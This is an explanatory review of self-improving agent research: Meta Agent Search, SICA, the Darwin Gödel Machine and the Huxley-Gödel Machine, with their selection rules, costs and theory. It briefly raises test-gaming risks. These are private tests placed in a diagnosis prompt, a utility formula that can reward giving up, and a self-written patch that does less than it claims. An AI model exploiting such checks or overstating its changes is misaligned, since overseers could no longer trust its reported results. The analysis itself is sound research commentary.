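The agents also transferred fairly well. Hu and colleagues ran the three best MGSM agents unchanged on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, the best of them scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The corresponding scores were 31.2% against 18.0% on GSM-Hard, a harder version, and 71.9 against 65.8 on DROP. The transferred agents had no clear advantage on MMLU (67.0% against 65.9%) or GPQA (29.9% against 31.6%).

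They also moved the top three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to other models. The best of the three scored 37.0% with GPT-4 and 48.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 23.0% and 39.3% for the best baseline on each model. But the agent with the scrambled feedback, which ranked first with GPT-3.5, did slightly worse than Self-Refine on both Claude models. Transfer is good evidence that some of the designs are useful beyond the questions used to select them, but it provides little evidence about how the search found them, since independent attempts could also have produced designs that transfer.

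### Whether the meta agent learns from its archive

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether reading the archive helps. They describe Meta Agent Search and similar systems as a loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating. If A is the archive, then in iteration t

Â = φ(A),
f_t ~ Π(· | Â),
s_t = eval(f_t),

and the new agent f_t joins A with its scores s_t. Here Π is the model that writes the design, and φ is the rule that selects which part of the archive goes into its prompt. El and colleagues changed only φ:

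- Cumulative: the prompt contains every design so far, as in Meta Agent Search.
- Parallel: the prompt contains only the seven hand-written starting designs. The meta agent never sees its own earlier work, so 30 iterations are simply 30 separate attempts.
- Evolutionary: the prompt contains the seven highest-scoring designs so far, as parents of the next one.

They used the same four benchmarks and two models as Hu and colleagues. They ran each version three times, chose the agent that did best on the training questions, and tested it on new ones.

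| Benchmark | Best starting design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

On every benchmark, the meta agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none. Only the difference on MGSM is large, and three runs are few for such a random process. Still, if the archive worked as intended, seeing the earlier designs should have clearly improved the results.

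El and colleagues conclude that selecting parents improves on the cumulative version, and the averages support that. The evidence that it improves on ignoring earlier designs is much weaker. The evolutionary version scored slightly higher on the training questions (60.3 against 60.0 for the best agent) and slightly lower on the new ones. Both versions put seven designs in the prompt, so only the content differed. On average, the meta agent did no better with its own best designs than with seven that people had written beforehand.

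A rising best score doesn't by itself show that the designs in a run built on one another, because the best of 30 separate attempts will usually beat the best of five.

The reason the full archive did harm is less clear. By the last iteration the prompt held 36 designs, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the prompt's length from that of the weak designs in it. Another possible cause is the request for novelty, which may push the meta agent further from workable designs as the list of designs to avoid grows. The harm extended beyond the winning agents, since the 15 best agents on MGSM averaged 22.4% in the cumulative version and 39.8% in the parallel one. Current models may handle a long archive better than GPT-4o did.

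The experiment lacks the most direct test of the stepping-stone argument, which would be a short prompt with low-scoring but unusual designs. The evolutionary version drops such designs once seven others score higher, and the cumulative version includes them among dozens of others. So the results are stronger evidence against how Meta Agent Search uses weak designs than against keeping them at all.

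### Diversity and cost

Asking for novelty should at least produce designs that behave differently from one another. El and colleagues compared which training questions each agent answered correctly and found that the agents often succeeded on the same ones. Agents from the cumulative version looked the least alike, but El and colleagues warn that their similarity measure makes agents that fail consistently look different from the rest. A second measure showed similar trends. On MGSM, 89.1% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 cumulative agents, compared with 95.3% for the parallel agents. The cumulative agents' greater variety therefore did not let them solve more problems together, and novelty search benefits from new behavior only if later designs build on it.

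El and colleagues also calculated how many questions an agent must answer before the search pays for itself, meaning that a correct answer costs less than with the best starting design. An agent's total cost is C₀ + nCᵢ, where C₀ is the cost of the search, Cᵢ the cost of one question and n the number of questions. The parallel version reached this point at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. It never did on the other two benchmarks, and the cumulative and evolutionary versions never did on any benchmark. These figures depend on model prices, but a cheaper search would not help where the new agent costs more per correct answer than the old one.

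Later work with stronger models also favours simple sampling. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic design systems, including that of Hu and colleagues, with self-consistency over five samples, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model. Self-consistency was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a set of very hard maths problems, on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the elaborate designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the generated systems and found that many of the assigned roles were redundant and that many systems amounted to self-consistency in practice.

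### An archive that serves only as reading matter

Keeping a weak design uses few resources, but in Meta Agent Search it has later value only if the meta agent identifies the useful part in a long prompt and reuses it correctly. The search never returns to a particular design to develop it further, and it doesn't record which earlier designs a new one drew on, except where the meta agent mentions them in the new design's description. So even after a run, nobody can use the archive's scores and code to calculate how well a given design's successors did or to estimate its later value.

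Other systems give the model less to read or organise it better. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which generates practice tasks for robots, shows the model a few related earlier tasks, then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that an archive organised by agent scatters the evidence about any one failure over many entries, so the model must piece it together again every round. Their system adds a running list of recurring failures, with the status of each and the results of earlier attempts to fix it. The model picks failures from the list and starts from an archived agent that has made useful progress on them, so an agent's overall score is no longer the only reason to return to it.

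On five benchmarks of multi-step tasks, ADIAS beat the strongest competing system by 25.2% on average, and removing either the list or the procedure that uses it reduced performance by up to 40.7%. Meta Agent Search was not among the competitors, but the result suggests that a current model can benefit from a record of earlier attempts if the record includes what each attempt was meant to fix and whether it worked.

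The Darwin Gödel Machine also goes back to agents in its archive, and there even a weak one can become a parent.

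## Treating coding score as ability to self-modify: SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent that does the coding tasks also edits its own code. Both systems use its results on those tasks to estimate how well it will edit that code.

Zhang and colleagues state the reasoning most fully. An agent's scaffold is a code repository, so changing it is a coding task. A higher score on a coding benchmark is therefore evidence that the agent will also make better changes to itself. They call this a key assumption of their work. Robeyns and colleagues write more cautiously that gains in coding ability may help with later improvement steps, "hopefully compounding".

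If the assumption holds, estimating later value takes much less computation. STOP had to run a whole optimisation to score one improver, but here a single pass through the benchmark measures both what an agent can do now and how well it can edit its own code. The assumption is fairly plausible for SWE-bench, because both the benchmark tasks and editing a scaffold require changing one thing in a repository without breaking others. A tool that replaces one string in a file, instead of rewriting the whole file, should prevent accidental damage in both cases.

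But SWE-bench tasks describe the problem to be solved, so they don't test whether an agent can choose good changes to make to itself. An agent may also write a good tool but use it poorly. Zhou cites a 2026 paper, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, that separates an agent's ability to change its scaffold from its ability to benefit from the changes.

This argument depends on which tasks are scored, as an earlier system shows. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets a model read and rewrite its own program while the program runs, including the part that makes the changes. In each round the model receives the latest score and a goal in words, and chooses whether to inspect, test or change its code, or continue to another round. No outside rule decides which version to build on, so the model has to detect a bad change and undo it. With GPT-3.5, the resulting agents scored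 slightly higher than those of Meta Agent Search on DROP, MMLU and GPQA, and clearly higher on MGSM (64.2% against 53.4%). In 100 further trials on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92 and ended below the starting agent's in 14, so immediate feedback was usually enough for the model to recover from a bad change. But a better score in school maths is weak evidence that an agent will edit code better, and Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in this system and in STOP do not always require the skills needed for self-improvement.

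### SICA: the best agent so far makes the next change

SICA stores every agent and its results in an archive. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The newest agent attempts all the benchmark tasks, and the program records its results.
2. The program finds the agent with the highest utility so far.
3. That agent studies the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it in its own code. The result is the next agent.

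SICA's starting agent is more elaborate than the DGM's. It has tools for opening and overwriting files and running commands, and it can pass work to sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. A separate model call, the overseer, checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck in a loop or off task. The agent may edit all of these components.

Robeyns and colleagues publish the record of a typical self-modification. The main agent calls a sub-agent that compares earlier versions, looks at the tasks with the best and worst results, and recommends a feature. A second sub-agent writes and debugs the feature, and a third tests it independently. Because SICA's agent chooses the change as well as implementing it, a better tool for analysing failures could directly improve the next self-modification.

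The utility combines the benchmark score with cost and speed:

U = 0.5 · p_score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_time / 300 s)).

Here p_score is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, p_cost is the cost in dollars and p_time is the time in seconds. The program stops any attempt that takes longer than 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility.

Cost and speed strongly affect the utility. A 10-percentage-point gain in the score adds 0.05, and so does saving $2 or 60 seconds per problem. The formula can even reward giving up. At the starting agent's average cost ($1.91) and time (130 seconds), a failed attempt earns about 0.34, while giving up immediately would earn almost 0.5. An attempt at that cost and time is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 31%, and the starting agent solved 17% of the SWE-bench tasks. The scores rose during the run, so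 the search evidently didn't favor giving up, but the example shows that a worse coding agent can have a higher utility.

This weakens the link to self-modification. Low cost and high speed are useful in a finished product, but the argument from coding ability gives no reason to expect a fast agent to make better changes to itself. According to Robeyns and colleagues, one self-modification may take the main agent about an hour, so a change that helps an agent finish within five minutes may do little for such a long task.

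### What SICA's run achieved

The main run lasted 15 iterations and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the agent, with o3-mini for the reasoning sub-agent. The tests included a fixed random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Robeyns and colleagues added two tests of their own, one on editing a file to match a target version and one on finding where a project defines a given symbol, such as a function name.

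| Measure | Starting agent | Agent 15 | Best value in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified sample | 17% | 51% | 53% (agent 14) |
| LiveCodeBench sample | 65% | 71% | 71% (agent 15) |
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 96% (agent 6) |
| Symbol location | 35% | 40% | 43% (agent 11) |
| Average cost per problem | $1.91 | $1.70 | $1.58 (agent 12) |
| Average time per problem | 130 s | 115 s | 104 s (agent 12) |

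The overall gain on SWE-bench, from 17% to 53%, is too large to be noise, even with 50 tasks. But part of it came from the agent getting more done within the five-minute time limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is short for SWE-bench and probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. With a longer limit, the starting agent would probably have scored higher and the gain would have been smaller.

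Individual agents' scores are much less reliable than the overall trend. Between agents 3 and 4, the SWE-bench score rose from 22% to 38%. The change listed for that iteration simplified the tests of an editing component to make the code easier to maintain, which is unlikely to have caused the agent to solve eight more tasks. The score fell to 27% at agent 13, then rose to 53% at agent 14.

SICA's rule probably would not have selected agent 14 to build on, even though it had the best SWE-bench score. If the four benchmarks count equally and the timeout penalty is left out, agent 14 has a utility of about 0.66, compared with 0.67 for agent 12, which was cheaper and faster. By the same rough calculation, agent 4 did not take the lead despite its jump on SWE-bench, because its costs rose and its LiveCodeBench score fell by 10 points.

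Gains outside SWE-bench were modest. On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 15 new agents scored below the starting agent. In a separate experiment on AIME 2024 (competition maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SICA found little improvement. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the agent system averaged 76% across the two. The main agent often passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning components interrupted the model's own reasoning. When the model can already do the task by itself, a scaffold adds little, so searching for a better one brings little improvement.

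SICA's runs also depended heavily on the agent's early ideas. Robeyns and colleagues found it difficult to get the agent to propose changes that were both new and feasible, and early features often led to variations on the same theme. In one run they describe, the agent fixated on caching open files. The main run shows a milder form of this. Of the 14 changes they list, ten concern editing files or displaying edits, and three more concern a tool for locating symbols.

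This is a problem for the argument that self-modification is coding. The agent could usually implement what it set out to build, but it had trouble choosing what to build, and coding benchmarks don't test that choice. An early change can also suggest ideas for later ones, whether or not it improves the agent's coding ability, and the agent's utility does not include that influence.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: from a failure to a new agent

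The DGM uses a separate model to decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues chose OpenAI's o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. The diagnosis prompt contains the agent's code, the record of a failed attempt at a benchmark task, the agent's proposed fix and the test results. o1 must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability rather than a fix for that task. The prompt also includes the benchmark's private tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and changes.

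The model writes its proposal as a GitHub issue, which the parent agent must resolve in its own repository. This makes the argument from coding ability stronger for the DGM than for SICA, because the agent's part in a self-modification closely resembles an SWE-bench task. But it also limits how far self-improvement can go. If an agent acquired change Y's log-sorting tool, o1 would still read the failure logs with the same prompt, so the tool could help only by changing what the logs contained. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do its own diagnosis.

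The new agent, or child, first attempts 10 tasks. It enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. It doesn't have to outperform its parent or reach a minimum score. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit a codebase. The program discarded the others because they could not modify themselves further.

Agents that pass this check attempt 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, an agent attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. On Polyglot, an agent must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50. This concentrates testing on promising agents, which makes sense when 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, but the scores of weak agents are less certain because they come from fewer tasks.

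The SWE-bench sample comes from only three software projects. Of the first 60 tasks, 35 come from Django, a web framework, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool. The other 140 come from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. An agent could therefore raise its score by getting better at the kinds of repair common in these projects. This is a modest concern, because the features that the DGM found, such as better editing tools, are fairly general.

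The Polyglot run has a larger problem. Its agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they modified themselves but o3-mini when they took the benchmark. The score therefore measured how well a scaffold worked with o3-mini, while the next self-modification depended on how well it worked with Claude. When Zhang and colleagues later tested the best Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3% on the full benchmark, against 32.0% for the starting agent. So about 80 iterations had hardly improved measured coding ability with the model that did the self-modification. Progress on Polyglot probably didn't come from a growing ability to edit code. The SWE-bench run used the same Claude model for both jobs, so it doesn't have this problem.

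### How the DGM chooses a parent

In SICA, the best agent so far makes every change, which might seem reasonable if a higher coding score means a better self-modifier. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the best agent should make every change, because it may lead to no further improvement, while a weaker agent may eventually lead to a better one.

The DGM therefore draws parents at random, with probabilities that depend on score and number of children. For an agent i with score α_i and n_i children that can still edit code, the weight is

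w_i = s_i · h_i, where s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α_i − α₀))) and h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i).

The constants are λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5. The DGM draws agent i with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights. It draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and the same agent can be drawn more than once. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, but no agent came close to one.

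The factor s_i rises with the score along an S-shaped curve. The constant α₀ is the score at which s_i equals one half, and λ sets how steep the curve is. The factor h_i is 1 for an agent with no working children, one half after the first and one third after the second. Together they give these weights:

| Score | No working children | One | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
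| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

A new agent that scores 50% is over ten times as likely to become a parent as a new agent that scores 20%. But once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The search therefore keeps moving away from agents it has already expanded many times.

Zhang and colleagues call h_i a novelty bonus, but unlike Lehman and Stanley's formula, it doesn't compare an agent's behaviour or code with anything else in the archive. Two nearly identical agents both receive the full bonus if neither has had a working child.

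h_i also ignores how well the children performed. Suppose two agents both score 40% and each has had three working children. The first agent's children all scored 45%, and the second's all scored 15%. Both parents have the same weight, although their records suggest that the first's next child will be better. The search still selects more often from a productive branch because the successful children have high scores of their own, but their success never raises the estimate of the parent.

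Children that fail the admission test are not counted, so an agent that keeps producing broken versions of itself keeps its full weight, while an agent that reliably produces working ones loses weight each time. This makes sense if the count is meant to spread the archive across many lines of descent. But it is backwards as an estimate of the ability to self-modify, because it penalises agents for succeeding at the most basic part of the task. Nearly half of all new agents failed the test in the SWE-bench run, so this could have affected many draws.

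Every eligible agent has some chance of selection, so no lineage is permanently closed. In a run of 80 iterations, though, that chance may be too small to matter. In an archive with 20 childless agents scoring 40%, a childless agent scoring 20% has less than a 1% chance of selection in each draw. The DGM gives slightly weaker agents a good chance of selection, but very weak ones have little chance unless they appear early.

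### Results and cost

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent scored 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, versions with a fixed modifier or with other ways of choosing parents did worse.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50-task sample. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent's score hardly changed, but the best agent's fell by more than seven points. One would expect such a drop after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the top agent is usually lucky as well as good. The gain on the full benchmark is therefore the better estimate, and it is still substantial.

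The same effect distorts the choice of parents during a search. Both systems favour agents with high scores, including those that happened to do well on their sample. SICA is more exposed to this error. It tests each agent once, so an agent with a lucky result makes every change until another agent beats its inflated utility. In the DGM, a lucky agent gets extra weight, but other agents can still be chosen, and the lucky agent's weight falls as it has children.

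Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run cost $22,000. At $350 for 60 tasks, testing the 41 or so admitted agents would account for about $14,000 of that, so most of the money went on measuring agents rather than modifying them. Polyglot was far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks with o3-mini, and they could afford three runs. These averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result was fairly stable.

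SICA cost about $470 per new agent ($7,000 for 15), versus $275 for the DGM. Their scores can't be compared directly because the two systems used different starting agents, SWE-bench tasks and time limits.

### Weak ancestors and strong ones

In the lineage that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, only the agents from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. Neither could have been the best agent at the time, so SICA's rule would not have built on them.

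The DGM's selection formula makes recovery from an early drop in score quite likely. Suppose the starting agent scores 20% and has four working children, one of which scores 18%. The weak child has a weight of about 0.039 and its parent about 0.009, so the search is about four times as likely to build on the child, despite its lower score. At iteration 4 the archive held at most five agents, so even a weak one had a good chance of selection. By iteration 56 the archive was much larger, and a weak agent was less likely to be selected.

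For another ancestor of the best agent, however, the score was a good guide to later value. Agent 24 replaced the command that overwrote whole files with one that replaced a single string. It scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it. A rule that favoured high scores would have found the same lineage.

Zhang and colleagues compare agent 24 with agent 6, which also aimed for finer control over editing but scored only 23.3%. Agent 6 added several modes to the old command, including edits by line number. They use the pair to show that one idea can succeed or fail depending on how an agent implements it, which is a reason to let the search try it more than once. But the printed code shows that agent 24 started from an editor that could already display selected lines, while agent 6 started from the original editor. Some of the difference in score may come from what each agent inherited.

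The pair also shows how hard it is to assign later value to a single change. If line viewing made string replacement more effective, then the earlier change was partly responsible for agent 24's success. The DGM's formula does not credit the earlier change for this, because an agent's score depends only on its own test results.

### What each rule takes as evidence

The difference between the two rules is clearest for changes X and Y. X passes 26 of 60 tasks, while Y passes 24 but makes later changes better. If both cost the same and take the same time, SICA gives X the higher utility and uses the agent with X to make the next change. The agent with Y stays in the archive, where a later agent may read about it and copy its tool, but SICA never uses it to modify itself. SICA estimates later value from current utility alone, and later results cannot change its estimate of Y.

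The DGM's formula gives X a weight of 0.34 and Y a weight of 0.27. If these are the only two agents, Y has a 44% chance in the first draw. If the DGM draws X and X has a working child, X's weight halves, so Y becomes considerably more likely than X to be drawn next, although the new child also competes for selection. The only evidence for Y is still its current score. Y's extra chance comes from being passed over, and an agent with the same score but no later value would gain exactly as much if it were passed over as often.

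Once the DGM expands Y, it starts to get direct evidence of Y's capacity to produce better agents. Suppose Y's first child passes 27 tasks. The child receives a weight of 0.38 based on its own score, so the search may well continue from it. But Y's weight falls from 0.27 to 0.13, just as it would have if the child had passed only five tasks, because the DGM adjusts Y's weight for the number of children it has and not for their scores.

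## Judging an agent by its descendants: the Huxley-Gödel Machine

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a child's test results change the estimate of its parent. For example, the estimate of agent Y rises if its first child passes 27 of 60 tasks and falls if the child passes only five.

Wang and colleagues first published the system in October 2025 and presented it orally at ICLR 2026. They built it on the DGM's released code and used nearly the same starting agent, so the two systems differ mainly in the rule that directs the search. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades in 1957.

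### The value of expanding an agent

The goal of the search is J(π), the expected utility of the agent it finally returns. The global metaproductivity (GMP) of an agent is the value this quantity takes if the search expands that agent next:

GMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax Score_π(a′) over all a′ in T_B ) ], with T_B drawn from p_π(· | T, a).

Here T is the current archive, a is the agent to expand, and π is the search policy, the full set of rules that direct the search. After expanding a, the search continues under π until the budget is spent, which leaves a final archive T_B. The search is partly random, so p_π is a probability distribution over final archives. The policy scores agents with Score_π and returns the one with the highest score, which "argmax" denotes. U and E have the same meaning as in J(π).

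In reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, a quantity like GMP is called an action value. The action value Q_π(s, x) is the expected total reward from taking action x in state s and then following policy π. In this search, the state is the archive and the action is the choice of agent to expand. The only reward comes at the end and equals the utility of the returned agent, so Q_π(T, a) equals GMP_π(T, a). At the start, the archive contains only the initial agent a₀, so GMP_π({a₀}, a₀) equals J(π). A search that maximises GMP may use its early steps to improve agents' ability to modify themselves rather than their benchmark scores, as long as this leads to a better final agent.

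GMP correctly guides the next step but is a poor measure of an individual agent. Suppose the archive holds agents X and Y, three expansions remain, and the policy will spend every expansion after the next one on Y's line. Expanding Y now leads to a final agent that passes 33 tasks. Expanding X now adds nothing, but the two expansions left for Y's line still lead to a final agent that passes 30. X therefore has a GMP equivalent to 30 passes, although neither X nor any of its descendants passes more than 26.

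Wang and colleagues consider GMP too broad to work with because one agent's modifications can affect the prospects of agents outside its clade, for example by giving the search new information.

### Restricting the value to one clade

Clade-metaproductivity (CMP) has almost the same definition, except that the final choice is limited to the agent's own clade:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax Score_π(a′) over all a′ in C(T_B, a) ) ], with T_B drawn from p_π(· | T, a).

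C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in the final archive. If the policy could see every agent's true utility and used it for the final choice, so that Score_π = U, the formula would simplify to the expected maximum:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(T_B, a) ].

In the example, CMP clearly separates X, at 26 passes, from Y, at 33. But an agent's CMP depends on the remaining budget and the policy, because its clade can't grow if the search never returns to it. When no expansions remain, an agent without descendants has a CMP equal to its own utility.

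### Theorem 1: what a perfect estimate would be enough for

Theorem 1 of the paper is that access to a CMP oracle is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. An oracle here is an imaginary source that returns the exact CMP of any agent on request. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Only the final agent counts. The machine receives no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable. An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or on what happened before it.
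- The machine knows the utility function, so it does not need to test agents.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's machine difficult, such as its single life and the time its proof search took. The conference version of the theorem also assumes a complete axiomatic system, one that can prove or disprove every statement. Gödel's incompleteness result rules out such a system for the original machine, so the theorem is about an idealised Gödel machine that can always find the proof it needs.

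The assumption about budget use is also only roughly true in practice. Wang and colleagues describe one agent from their runs that modifies itself several times within a single expansion. The printed patch does less than this description suggests, since its error-repair function only writes messages about repairs it "would attempt". The experimental budget also counts evaluations, which are unnecessary under the theorem's assumptions.

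For the proof, Wang and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as a sequence of decisions about two agents, a parent a_p and its newest child a_c, with b units of budget left:

1. The machine accepts or rejects the child. If it accepts, the child becomes the new parent. If it rejects, the old parent remains.
2. The agent it has chosen, a, modifies itself and produces a new child. The state changes from (T, a_p, a_c, b) to (T plus the new child, a, the new child, b − 1).
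3. When the budget reaches zero, the machine returns either the current parent or the current child.

Consider what can happen after the machine has chosen a. The next parent is a or its new child, the parent after that is one of these or a further descendant, and so on. Every agent that the machine can still return is therefore in the clade of a. Restricting the final choice to that clade, as CMP does, excludes nothing that was still available. CMP therefore equals the action value:

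CMP_π((T, a_p, a_c, b), a) = Q_π((T, a_p, a_c, b), a).

A rejected child still belongs to its parent's clade, although the machine can no longer return it. The proof therefore sets Score_π to 1 for the agent that the machine returns and 0 for all others, so rejected agents never affect the result.

The machine can now query the oracle for the CMP of the parent and of the child. The parent's CMP is the expected final utility if the machine rejects the child, and the child's CMP is the expected final utility if it accepts. The machine accepts the child if the child's CMP is higher and otherwise keeps the parent. A Gödel machine reaches the same decision by proof.

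The oracle has to give values for the policy that follows its own answers. The finite budget keeps this definition from being circular. When one modification remains, only the final choice comes after it, so the values are fixed. They determine the best decision when two modifications remain, and one can work backwards in this way to the start.

### Why the theorem does not extend to an archive

The proof assumes that the machine discards everything outside the chosen clade. The HGM instead keeps an archive and can return any agent in it, so CMP and the action value can differ.

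Suppose a parent agent has a true pass rate of 60%, its child has a rate of 30%, and one modification remains. Modifying the parent would produce an agent at 65%. Modifying the child would produce an agent at either 90% or 30%, with equal probability.

| Next step | CMP | Expected result with an archive (GMP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modify the parent | 65% | 65% |
| Modify the child | (90 + 30)/2 = 60% | (90 + 60)/2 = 75% |

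A Gödel machine that can keep only its current pair should reject the child, because a failed gamble would leave it at 30%. A search with an archive should take the gamble, because it can still return the old parent if the gamble fails. The child's CMP leaves out this fallback. So even with a perfect oracle, choosing the agent with the highest CMP would not always be best for the HGM, though it would account for later gains that a benchmark score misses.

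The theorem also applies only to exact values. It does not bound how much worse the decisions become when the estimates contain errors, so its guarantee does not apply to the HGM, which uses a rough estimate in place of the oracle. The theorem supports the choice of what to estimate, but evidence for the estimate itself has to come from experiments.

### The pooled pass rate

The HGM estimates CMP from the test results that a clade has collected so far. For each agent it adds up all the passes and failures in the clade:

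passes_C(a) = Σ passes(a′) and failures_C(a) = Σ failures(a′), summed over all a′ in C(a).

The estimate is the pooled pass rate:

ĈMP(a) = passes_C(a) / (passes_C(a) + failures_C(a)).

When an agent completes a task, the program updates the counts of that agent and all its ancestors, so a single result can affect many estimates.

The table applies this to X and Y. It assumes that each agent attempts all 60 tasks, that X's new descendants pass 26 each, and that Y's pass 27, 30 and 33.

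| New descendants in each clade | Pooled pass rate of X | Pooled pass rate of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26/60 = 43.3% | 24/60 = 40.0% |
| One | 52/120 = 43.3% | 51/120 = 42.5% |
| Two | 78/180 = 43.3% | 81/180 = 45.0% |
| Three | 104/240 = 43.3% | 114/240 = 47.5% |

Y overtakes X once Y has two descendants. Before its first expansion, Y's pooled pass rate is its own pass rate, so the HGM has no more evidence of Y's later value than SICA or the DGM would have.

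The first of Wang and colleagues' two main reasons for pooling is that a modest ancestor can be valuable if its descendants keep improving. The pooled rate gives the ancestor credit for them, while a line that has stopped improving loses priority. The success-story algorithm also gave credit in hindsight, but it credited a change with whatever happened later in time. The HGM credits an agent only with what its own descendants achieve, so progress in another branch doesn't change Y's estimate.

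The second reason is that a clade has more test results than any one of its members. With 15 results and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. If four such agents form a clade, their 60 results reduce it to about 6.5 points. This helps a search that runs only a few tests per agent, although the added precision applies to the clade's average, whereas CMP concerns the agent the search would finally select from the clade.

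The pooled rate also gives more weight to agents that have been tested more. Suppose a clade contains one agent that passes 30 of 50 tasks and another that passes 2 of 10. Their scores of 60% and 20% average 40%, but the pooled rate is 32/60, or 53%. The HGM is designed to test its better agents more, so the pooled rate moves towards the best scores in the clade. Wang and colleagues call this a soft maximum.

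Some inherited features might matter only to descendants, which is another reason to evaluate whole clades. Many agents in the HGM's runs saved their changes in a patch file, a list of added and removed lines, usually under the same name. When a descendant changed that file, its own patch recorded edits to earlier edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that this record could encourage far-sighted modifications because it documents how one change influenced the next. They themselves found the nested files very hard to read, and they report no measurement of whether the agents benefit.

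### Choosing the agent to expand

The HGM chooses which agent to expand by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution that represents what the test results imply about the agent's clade, and it expands the agent with the highest draw. If it always expanded the agent with the highest pooled pass rate, a clade with only three results could look bad by chance and the search would never return to it.

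The distribution is a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) makes every pass rate equally likely and represents complete ignorance. If one starts from there and observes s passes and f failures, the result is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). More results make the distribution narrower. For expansion, the HGM draws from

Beta( τ(1 + passes_C(a)), τ(1 + failures_C(a)) ).

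The multiplier τ controls how much chance affects the choice. It equals B/b, where B is the total budget and b is what remains, so it rises from 1 at the start to 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. Multiplying both parameters by τ leaves the mean unchanged but narrows the distribution, as if the search had collected τ times as much evidence.

Considering only these two agents, with their results from before either is expanded, Y's draw exceeds X's about 36% of the time at the start of a run, about 30% halfway through, and about 12% when a tenth of the budget remains. This decline is reasonable, because finding a productive line is useful only if the search has time left to develop it. If Y appears late, it will probably remain unexpanded.

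*Beyond the Node* (2026), which uses clade-level Thompson sampling to design heuristics automatically, has a similar multiplier for a similar reason. Standard Thompson sampling implicitly assumes unlimited time, so it keeps exploring when a search with a fixed budget should be settling on its best option.

The multiplier also scales the two ones in the formula, which are assumptions rather than results, so an agent with no results has a distribution of Beta(τ, τ). This distribution is flat at the start of a run but concentrates around 50% towards the end. On a benchmark where good agents pass about 30%, such as Polyglot, an untested agent's draw would exceed 30% about 97% of the time when τ is 10. The printed algorithm chooses among "expandable" parents without defining the word. If untested agents qualify, late expansions on a hard benchmark could often go to them.

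### Testing one task at a time

SICA and the DGM test every new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as they create it. Wang and colleagues object that an agent that fails nine tasks in a row then goes on using up tests, while the search ignores an older and more promising agent. In the HGM, each evaluation is a single agent attempting a single task, and the search chooses the agent afresh each time. It uses Thompson sampling here too, but with the agent's own results instead of its clade's:

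Beta( τ(1 + passes(a)), τ(1 + failures(a)) ).

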